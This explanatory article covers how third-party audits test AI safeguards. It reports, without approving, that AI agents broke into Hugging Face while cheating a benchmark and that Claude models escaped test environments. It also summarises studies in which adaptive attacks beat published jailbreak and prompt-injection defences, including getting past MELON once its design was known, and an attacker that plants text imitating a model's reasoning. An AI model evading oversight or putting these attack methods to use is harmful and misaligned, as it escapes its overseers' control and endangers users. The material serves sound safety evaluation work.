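# How much access, time and attacking power a third-party AI robustness audit needs

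## What does a third-party robustness audit claim?

In a third-party robustness audit of an AI model, people from outside the provider (the company that develops or serves the model) try to get past the model's safeguards and then report how well the safeguards held up. Providers build safeguards so that the public can use a capable model without also getting dangerous help, such as help making a nerve agent. Outsiders do the audit because a provider's own assurances are weak evidence that the safeguards work against a determined attacker.

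Outside evaluators of AI models include the UK government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), the non-profits METR and FAR.AI, and the commercial firm Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The field is small and young. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. At an October 2024 workshop described on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that AI companies write their own tests and grade themselves. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had once been a penetration tester (someone who breaks into software with permission). He said that penetration testing had set rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, but that when he found flaws in AI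 models he just wrote a paper and put it online.

The question became pressing in autumn 2026. Over the summer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's internal agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had escaped test environments and entered real organisations' systems. Both companies then pledged to admit embedded assessors, who are outside auditors working inside the provider for a period, and six large AI companies signed a White House document promising to work with an external auditor or evaluator. In October the evaluators and the companies were still arguing over who controls publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. In the summer's incidents, models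 acted in ways their developers had not intended, without an outside attacker prompting them, so robustness is only part of what these assessors will examine, though they can easily claim too much about it.

### The vocabulary

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness broadly as a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change, such as when fog obscures a car's camera. Adversarial robustness is narrower and covers only deliberate attacks. It is the kind that matters for safeguards, because people try to defeat them. A robust model refuses a plain request for a nerve-agent recipe and still refuses when the same request is presented as chemistry homework.

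A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse or hijacking of a model, such as a filter that screens each answer before the user sees it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes three kinds. System safeguards apply to people who already have access, access safeguards keep people out altogether (for example, by banning an account), and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

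A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid, for example a weapons question passed off as a scene in a novel. If one jailbreak works across most of the forbidden requests in a domain, it is a universal jailbreak. Prompt injection is text planted in material that the model reads, such as a hidden line on a web page telling an email assistant to forward its user's mail. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. (Usage varies a little here: the OECD's summary of a US government taxonomy lists "direct" prompt injection next to the indirect, planted kind.)

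The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. For example, a provider might pay chemists to spend two weeks trying to get synthesis help out of an unreleased model. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. It might begin with "a lone user with a paid account, no knowledge of the filters and a free weekend". The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), on which the OECD's summary is based, classifies attacks in much the same way, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

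### The parts of a robustness claim

Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, as judged by stated criteria. Their example is an image classifier that must stay above a minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a given severity. A claim about safeguards needs more parts because attackers, unlike random noise, have money and time and can learn from failed attempts and try again.

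The AI Security Institute asks developers to start from a usage policy, which typically forbids users from doing something, and turn that into a requirement that the safeguards prevent it. It also suggests adding the threat actors and any assumptions. A complete claim has seven parts. In the table below, the middle column gives an invented example, and the right-hand column lists what a reader cannot tell from the sentence "the model resists jailbreaks".

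| Part | A complete claim | What "the model resists jailbreaks" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The March release with all filters on, as customers reach it | Whether customers use the version that the auditors attacked |
| Forbidden outcome | Usable step-by-step help with making a nerve agent | Whether it concerns weapons, insults or everything in the usage policy |
| Attacker | Four experienced red-teamers, one a chemist, who revise their attacks after each refusal | Whether anyone skilled took part, or a script ran through an old list |
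| Access | Paid accounts; answers visible, filters and model internals hidden | Whether a better-informed attacker would get further |
| Time | Three weeks | An afternoon or half a year |
| Budget | 50,000 queries and $20,000 of computing power | Whether the attackers stopped because they ran out of ideas or out of money |
| Success criterion | One answer that two chemists independently judge usable | Whether one leak in a thousand attempts counts as resistance |

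The last two rows can change a verdict even when the model stays the same. With ten attempts, attackers using prompt injection succeed about half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed roughly 7% of the time (since 0.93 to the tenth power is about one half). An auditor who allowed one attempt could then report 93% resistance, while an auditor who allowed ten could report 50%, and both would be right. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) also frames the question statistically, as how often, and under which transformations of a request, a model produces what it should refuse.

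Published work sometimes specifies the attacker. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which audits defences that screen a model's inputs, assumes an attacker who can only send queries, does not know which defence is in place, and uses publicly circulating prompts without adapting them. The paper justifies using such a weak attacker by arguing that a defence which fails against off-the-shelf attacks cannot credibly claim to withstand better ones. This argument supports trusting the audit's failures but gives no comparable reason to trust its passes.

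FAR.AI is similarly careful in the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers weapons-related and cyberattack requests. It reports that some systems resist "the jailbreak families we tested", which were widely accessible. A customer who shortens this to "resists jailbreaks" leaves out the attacker and budget the result applies to, and probably the domain as well.

The version matters because robustness claims go out of date as providers update models and attackers find new jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because of new jailbreaks. One practitioner in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues described robustness as valid only for a specific context and time. techUK (2024), the technology trade association, noted that the institute did not intend its evaluations as verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe".

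### The October 2026 list of requirements

The paper by Owotogbe and colleagues is the most systematic attempt so far to say what a robustness audit has to settle. The team screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and drew 43 requirements from them. It then asked 128 practitioners about these requirements, and their comments led to a 44th, on components that the audited organisation does not control. Several requirements concern how strong a conclusion an audit can support. An audit should define its claim and justify what it leaves out. It should state what the auditors could and could not inspect, for how long, and how those restrictions limit the conclusion. If a shortage of time, people or computing power forces a smaller test, the conclusion should cover only what the auditors assessed.

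The survey found broad agreement (81% of 5,504 ratings), but this is weaker support than it looks. About 40% of respondents had less than a year's experience of robustness assessment or auditing, and another 41% had one to three years. More than half were aged 18 to 24. Statements such as "audits should document their limitations" are also hard to object to, and the paper acknowledges that respondents may have answered favourably because the requirements sounded desirable. Deloitte, which sells audits, helped fund the research but, according to the paper, had no role in the design or analysis.

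Nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit, and the paper does not specify how to implement it. The list works best as a set of blanks that an audit report has to fill in. It contains no figure for how many hours, attempts or skilled people would be enough.

### Audits and their neighbours

An audit judges whether observations from tests, together with documents, logs and whatever else the auditors are allowed to see, support the claim. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through what the supporting argument could look like for misuse safeguards. It uses a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

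Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. The UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, described "human uplift" evaluations, which assess how much more a model helps a bad actor carry out a harmful task than existing tools such as internet search do. A provider can use the results to judge how much harm could follow if its safeguards fail, but not how easily they would fail.

Ordinary safety testing is easy to confuse with a robustness audit because both look for harmful answers. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) first runs unmodified prompts to set a baseline, then measures how the system does under jailbreaks. It treats safety and robustness as related but separate properties, because a system can refuse every plain harmful request and still answer a disguised one. The comparison can mislead, because some developers may train a system to recognise the marks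 of a jailbreak and reject any prompt that has them, even a harmless one. Such a system can score better under jailbreaks than on unmodified prompts, but it may still miss jailbreaks that lack the familiar marks.

NPR lists reviews of company procedures as a separate kind of evaluation. Reviewers might check whether the provider ran the tests it promised and whether somebody had the authority to delay a release. A provider could pass every check and still release a model that a determined user could break within hours.

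Of the claims related to an audit's, certified robustness sounds the strongest. A certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a classifier *f* and an input *x*, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* within some distance ε of *x*. No attacker can change the classifier's answer while staying within that distance, whatever their knowledge, skill or budget. The proof doesn't cover inputs farther than ε from *x*. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly describe formal verification as assessing whether a condition holds within a defined region of inputs, or with a stated probability.

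Open-ended text does not fit into such a region. A jailbreak may share almost no words with the plain request it stands in for, and no agreed measure of distance includes every disguised version of a forbidden request and excludes innocent requests. "Usable help with a weapon" isn't a mathematically defined output either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound for localised attacks, but for jailbreaks and prompt injection it offers, as a hypothesis, a formula whose parameters come from a sample of attacks. The only available way to test a chatbot's safeguards is therefore to have attackers search for failures.

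### False passes and false alarms

The auditors' search for a break can go wrong in two ways. In a false pass, they report that the safeguards hold even though the kind of attacker the claim describes could get through. In a false alarm, they report a break where there is none.

The claim in a robustness audit is that none of the attempts a specified attacker could make would succeed. The auditors try only some of those attempts, and because models answer with some randomness, repeating an attack counts as a further attempt. A single genuine success refutes the claim, as long as the specified attacker could have made the same attempt. If every attempt fails, the claim may still be false, because one of the untried attempts might succeed. Auditors with less time, less skill or fewer queries make fewer of the possible attempts, which can cause them to miss real breaks but not to find false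 ones. The errors from a limited attack are therefore mainly false passes.

False alarms can also occur when auditors step outside *A*, for instance by exploiting a view of the filters that the attacker in the claim does not have, or when answers are graded wrongly. Auditors often use a language model to judge whether answers are harmful, but according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), such judges do not measure adversarial robustness reliably. Attackers can also target the judge itself. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacks on one small judge model succeeded on 73.8% of test prompts, and on 19.3% when a committee of seven models did the judging. Bad grading can cause either false alarms or missed attacks. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred would produce about a hundred false breaks in 10,000 attempts, so large automated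 audits need people to check the hits. A chemist can do this by reading the answer behind each hit, but a missed attack leaves no answer to check.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gives an idea of how large a false pass can be. He tested ten publicly available guardrail models, which are filters that sort harmful prompts from harmless ones, on 1,445 prompts from 21 categories of attack. The model with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, got 91.0% right on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on new ones. The accuracy of another model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, fell by only 6.5 points. Some of the gap may exist because the new prompts were harder, and sorting prompts accurately is not the same as resisting a persistent attacker. Still, an auditor who had used only the public prompts would have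 ranked Qwen3Guard-8B highly and missed its low accuracy on new ones.

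## Why must the attackers adapt, and must some of them be human?

Young ran the same 1,445 prompts against all ten filters. A fixed list like this, run unchanged against every system, is a static attack set. It takes little effort to run and gives figures that people can compare across models. But a real attacker who wants forbidden help can read the refusal, reword the request and try again, and after fifty rounds may have a prompt that no list contains. An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to the defence it faces.

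Static attack sets also become less useful over time. Their attacks worked against earlier models, and the people who build defences have often seen them and may have trained on them. A model may therefore refuse every attack in the set only because it has learned those particular attacks.

The same thing had already happened with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers published many defences against this. Attack papers, including Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues' in 2020, then broke one defence after another. Some of the broken defences had appeared at top conferences, and the attacks were mostly variants of simple ones already known. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount this history and complain that language-model defences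 are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago.

Part of the reason is that text is harder to attack automatically than images. With images, a program can calculate which change to the picture most increases the classifier's error, and such programs broke defences far better than people could. Text comes in separate words, and changing one word can shift an answer unpredictably. GCG, a well-known attack that uses this kind of calculation on text, makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to tune a prompt ending of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Many researchers instead used old lists of attacks, or ready-made attack programs with small budgets.

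### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, posted their study in October 2025, and it has since been on the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. They tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success near zero. Against each defence, the researchers used the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power.

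All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate inputs, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the promising ones, and updates the approach before the next round. The team ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks calculate their proposals from the model's internals, as the image attacks did.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for proposals that score well.
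- Search keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model write variations on the better ones.
- Human red-teamers write, judge and revise the attempts themselves.

The table below shows the best results the automated attacks achieved. Except for Data Sentinel, each result is the share of attack goals reached, so a goal counts once however many attempts it took.

| Family | Intended mechanism | Result of the adaptive attack |
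|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording reminds the model which text to obey | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 95% or more; RPO, 98% |
| Training | The developer trains the model further on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
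| Secret knowledge | A hidden check catches attackers who don't know about it | MELON, 76%, or 95% once the attacker knew its design; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

The defences had let through far fewer static attacks, as few as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and a reported 2% for MetaSecAlign. The figures in the table come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

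Attackers can break a defence more often when they adapt to its design, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same action in both runs, planted text has probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The search attack still reached 76% of its goals without any information about this design, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacker the design, it soon wrote attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. An auditor who didn't know how MELON worked would have missed about a fifth of the possible breaks.

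The headline figure of "above 90% for most" holds less well for GPT-5 Mini, the most resistant of the four models that Nasr and colleagues tested with the defences. On that model, the search reached between 47% and 81% of its goals, depending on the defence, and 75% with no defence. They believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. They also write that prompting defences add no robustness, although Spotlighting coincided with a drop from 75% to 47% on this model. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because results vary a lot between runs of the search.

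The standard static attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel assistants, had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, both with no defence and with each of the seven defences. A tester who had only that attack could not have told a protected model from an unprotected one, and would have given both a perfect score.

The team left out of its 12 defences designs in which the model settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted text then cannot change the plan and most of the chosen attacks would fail automatically. Those designs suit only some tasks. The team also grants that filters a determined attacker can beat still stop casual ones. A provider could therefore honestly base a robustness claim on a static test, as long as it specifies an attacker who copies prompts from the internet and gives up when they fail.

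Other groups have found the same pattern. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success consistently above 50%. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker's success rate against a simulated customer-management system rose from about 37% at the first iteration to over 85% within three and close to 100% after ten. A test of that system that stopped after one iteration would have missed more than half of the attacks that succeeded within three.

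### A crowd against one algorithm

The human part of the study was an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant in material that an AI agent would read, watched a stream of the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants which defences might be running. Participants collectively beat every challenge, but most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six model settings.

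Nasr and colleagues then compared people with the search algorithm on the 29 scenarios both had attempted. The algorithm, allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of them. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

The crowd had a big advantage in this comparison because up to several hundred people could try each scenario, and one success by any of them counted for the whole group. The algorithm had a single run with no restarts. If its runs were independent and the scenarios equally hard, a second run would have raised its success rate from 69% to about 90%, and four runs would have reached 99%. Some scenarios were surely harder than others, so the real gain would have been smaller, but the crowd's 100% is still weak evidence that a person is better than a program.

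The individual results are more relevant to an audit, because a team of three or four people is much closer to one very good attacker than to the crowd. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the algorithm, and the other two did worse than it. People did work under some handicaps. The scoring rewarded short attacks, and when the algorithm faced a filter, it could see the filter's confidence score. In 2025, then, one very good attacker was roughly level with this algorithm on these tasks.

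### GPT-Red

Nine months later, OpenAI reported a contrary result. Automated attackers had long been poor at inventing new attacks. In an earlier post on red-teaming, OpenAI wrote that they often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. By December 2025, in a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI claimed that an attacker it had trained could find new, realistic prompt injections from start to finish. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the strongest version of that attacker so far.

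*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model through self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. Each round starts from an ordinary task, such as web research or coding. The attacker gets a harmful goal and one place where it may write, such as a single search result. It can try drafts on the defender and see what the defender does before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if the final attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

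As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI uses many defenders. The training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts over three weeks to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to do the harm and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI used the contest as a human baseline for GPT-Red, rebuilding the scenarios and having GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. In its announcement,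 *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

The 13% may not represent skilled people. The announcement describes both figures as shares of scenarios, but the paper calls them average attack success rates. An average would include the failed attacks of weak participants, whereas in the 2025 comparison one success by anyone was enough. In the same experiment as the 13%, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human figure by writing a single attack that it couldn't test, which also suggests that the human baseline was modest.

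The human contestants and GPT-Red also differed in effort. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and that contestants moved freely between models whose names they couldn't see. GPT-Red had trained against earlier OpenAI models and could concentrate on one target. Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that GPT-Red is not always better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries.

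Even so, counting alone can't explain such a large gap, and GPT-Red did well elsewhere. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. People had described the system to GPT-Red, provided the simulation and chosen the three goals.

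The GPT-Red paper also has some of the cleanest evidence that adaptation helps, because one experiment kept the attacking model, the target and the number of queries the same in both versions. In one version the model made unconnected attempts, and in the other it revised its attack after each reply. Revising worked better, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

### When the attacker has also trained the defender

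OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. In the rebuilt contest, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 fell below 4%. This is good for users, but it is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker that tested it. Nasr and colleagues similarly note that training image classifiers against strong attacks gave them real robustness, but only to the kinds of attack included in the training.

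Wallace and colleagues held back whole categories of task, and the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, so that they could test GPT-5.6 on material it had not been trained on. Its resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although some of the recorded failures come from ambiguous or wrongly labelled cases.

They also replayed the attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest. None worked on GPT-5.6, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. This was a static test even though people wrote the attacks, because they wrote them for older models and never saw a reply from GPT-5.6. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 withstands human attackers.

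### Seven experts, with machines alongside

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) allows a better comparison because its human attackers were paid specialists. The paper proposes a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Models can read the picture well but are less likely to follow instructions in it. The team attacked its own defence with reinforcement learning, with a search by AI agents, and with seven expert red-teamers who worked 144 hours in total for about $20,000. The experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model.

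The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attack succeeded. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The first figure in each cell is without the defence and the second is with it.

| Model | Seven fixed attacks | Seven experts | Experts and machines pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 14.3 → 11.9 | 14.3 → 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 16.7 | 19.0 → 16.7 |
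| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2 → 7.7 | 47.6 → 21.4 | 83.3 → 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 97.6 → 7.1 | 97.6 → 9.5 |

The fixed-attack column covers 130 cases in four settings, while the others cover 42 to 45 banking cases. This difference can't explain the result for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a smaller set of only banking and office tasks, three of the fixed attacks had an average success rate of just 2.2% against it, and the experts then broke it in nearly every banking case. Claude Opus 4.7 would have received a perfect score if tested only with the fixed attacks.

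The last two columns show what the machines added. Against GPT-5.4 mini without the defence, the experts succeeded in 47.6% of cases, and the machines' attacks raised the total to 83.3%. Three extra banking cases could account for only a few points of that increase. Against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two most resistant models without the defence, the machines added nothing. That comparison is slightly unfair to the machines, because they had developed their attacks against other models, while the experts had worked on these two directly. Still, an audit with only one kind of attacker would have missed many of the successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini. On the other two models, an audit that used only machine attacks developed for other targets might have missed most of them.

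The study also shows that adaptive attackers don't defeat every defence. Turning text into pictures cut the pooled success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 97.6% to 9.5%. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the experts did not attack directly, the rate fell only from 100% to 97.8%. A static test could not have shown either the size of the problem on Haiku or the defence's failure on Gemini. The seven fixed attacks had a success rate of only 49.2% on Gemini with the defence on.

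### What people still add

People can notice a problem that nobody asked them to look for. For example, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red-teamers found cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice in speech mode. Before an automated attacker can start, somebody has to think of a goal for it and a way to score its progress.

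Humans' lead over automated attackers in inventing ways to reach a given goal has shrunk. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search algorithm's attacks. But GPT-Red's precursor found a strategy that was new to OpenAI at the time, although another research group discovered it independently. The attacker plants text that imitates the target model's reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own reasoning. Such attacks worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time.

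Written advice from people may not add much either. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) tested an automated attacker with no guidance, with guidance written by people, and with guidance it had developed from its own experience. On one target, the success rates per case were 77.5%, 78.3% and 93.2% respectively. The comparison didn't test human-guided search, in which a person watches the attack and steers it.

A human attacker can recognise a near miss. If the only score is success or failure, a search algorithm can't distinguish a hopeless attempt from one that almost worked. Nasr and colleagues had a second language model mark each attempt from 1 to 10 and comment on it. This helped, but automatic scoring can be exploited. Their reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Someone reading the attempts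 would spot that quickly. GPT-Red also narrows the gap between automated and human attackers, since it sometimes has access to everything the target did after reading the attack.

Domain knowledge is probably the strongest reason to keep human attackers. The comparisons with human red-teamers above used prompt injections, where a program can usually check whether the agent sent the money or changed the price. A program can't as easily check whether an answer about a nerve agent would work in a laboratory. A chemist can judge that, and can also see which part of an evasive answer revealed something useful. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks of this kind, and on attacks that use several messages or images. So there is least evidence for replacing people in tests of weapons safeguards, where a false pass could do the most harm.

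### What machines add

Machines add volume first of all. OpenAI points out that human exercises take a long time and can't produce the quantity or variety of attacks needed to train a robust model. That argument is stronger for training than for auditing, because a developer needs many attacks to train on, while an auditor needs only one genuine break. Volume still helps an auditor find rare breaks. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end, so the attackers had not run out of successful attacks when it closed.

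Automated attacks are also easier to repeat than human ones. Participants in the 2025 contest put more effort into some scenarios than others, and a human team can't test next month's version in the same state of mind. A program can attack both versions with the same budget and settings, and repeated runs show how much the results depend on luck. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks, running each attacker three times. The two did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red kept making progress after GPT-5.5 stalled. Programs can also reuse the attacks that people find. Zhang and colleagues replayed every successful attack, human or automated, against all six models they covered.

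### How much should an audit rely on each?

Nasr and colleagues hold that auditors cannot yet rely entirely on automated methods. They urge companies to keep using human red-teamers and to tell them about every defence in the system. OpenAI favours automation, arguing that human effort cannot keep up with models that improve quickly and do more kinds of work. Despite the contrast in their headline numbers, the two sides partly agree. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red, and Nasr and colleagues expect automated attacks to improve.

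The evidence that attackers must adapt is much stronger than the evidence for choosing human or automated attackers. It comes from several research groups and covers both jailbreaks and prompt injection, and adaptive attacks often have far higher success rates than static ones. An audit that runs only a static set of attacks can support claims only about attackers who copy old prompts.

Whether some of the attackers must be human depends more on the claim being tested. For prompt injection with a clear goal, a strong automated attacker may now find more than a small human team would, and an audit without such an attacker is likely to miss successful attacks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, nobody has shown that automated attackers can succeed without experts to steer them and judge the answers. In both cases, a person has to choose the goals and look for harms that the goals don't cover.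 The evidence best supports using skilled people who direct automated attackers and also try their own ideas.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals can't get it. An outside auditor therefore has to build a weaker attacker, rely on people, or ask OpenAI to run GPT-Red for it. If the auditor has OpenAI run GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, it will be testing the model with an attacker the model has already trained against.

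## How much must the auditor see, and can anything replace access?

An outside auditor who can't use a provider's best automated attacker can still ask to see more of the system than an ordinary attacker sees. Suppose a chatbot passes every request through an input filter, then the model, then an output filter. The user gets the same refusal whichever of them stopped the request, so an auditor who sees only the refusal has to guess where the attack failed. If the auditor can also see that the output filter stopped it, they know the attack got past the input filter and the model, and can concentrate on the output filter.

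*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the vocabulary that later papers on access have built on. It divides access to a system into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and adds outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developers built and deployed the system. As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of leading models had all been black-box, sometimes with a little documentation.

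### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, auditors send inputs and read outputs. That is enough for static attack sets, human red-teaming and automated searches that need only the outputs, any of which can expose a weak safeguard. But auditors will tend to miss failures that nobody would think to look for, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger, perhaps an odd phrase, that makes the model behave differently). They cannot test every input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

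Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or a filter's score for a request. These signals show which failed attacks came closer to working. If a change of wording cuts the probability of a refusal from 99.9% to 90%, the auditor will probably read a refusal both times, but the probabilities show that the new wording is better. They also let the auditor estimate how the model behaves with fewer queries, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). But a grey-box auditor sees only the signals the provider chose to expose. A filter's scores, for example, help the auditor attack that filter but reveal little about the model behind it.

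With white-box access, auditors can see and change everything inside the model. That includes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling a request) and its gradients (which show how a small change in one of these numbers would change the output). Auditors can then run gradient attacks such as GCG, which often produce gibberish that a person would never try. They can also alter the activations directly, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it still has dangerous knowledge it normally withholds.

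White-box attacks matter for closed systems too. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box attack on an openly available model and trying the resulting text on the closed one. White-box access to a model does not include the systems around it, such as filters and account bans, unless the provider opens those as well. It also can't rule out every jailbreak, because nobody can yet read a large model's internals well enough.

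Outside-the-box access means access to documents, code, training data, internal test results and conversations with staff. In a robustness audit, it mainly helps the auditors decide where to look. For example, if an internal report shows that the provider tested its filters almost entirely in English, the auditors could start with other languages. Documents can also reveal that the provider knew about a weakness and didn't fix it. They can't show that an attack works, so the auditors still have to try it.

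Outside-the-box access isn't a step above white-box access, because an auditor can have either one without the other. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, its researchers worked in OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

### Switches for testing safeguards

For an audit of safeguards, four particular permissions matter more than the general labels:

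- Turning the filters off leaves only the model's own refusal training, so the auditors can tell how much of the protection comes from the filters.
- A helpful-only model has no refusal training. With the filters on, it shows what the filters catch when the model itself resists nothing. With the filters off, it shows how much dangerous help the model could give if every safeguard failed.
- Visible filter decisions show which part of the system stopped a request. If the filter also gives a score, they show how close the request came.
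- Visible reasoning is the working that a model writes out before it answers. It can show whether the model refused because it recognised a danger or simply didn't know the answer. Some filters are reasoning models themselves, and their working can show what in a request they reacted to.

Testing the parts separately can take far fewer attempts than testing the whole system. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one attack in a hundred gets past each of the two filters and the model, independently. One in a million then gets past all three. Auditors who can test only the whole system would have about a 1% chance of seeing any success in 10,000 attempts. If they can test each part alone, a few hundred attempts on each would probably expose all three weaknesses. They would still have to find one request that exploits all three at once before claiming a break, because a disguise that fools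 the input filter may also confuse the model.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the best-documented use of these switches, the UK AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, a team at the institute looked for universal jailbreaks against the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also turned off account bans, as well as chosen safeguards so that the team could test individual parts. They met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to what the institute found.

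The team's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its filters further. Testing the complete product also exposed configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, which a test of the filters alone could have missed.

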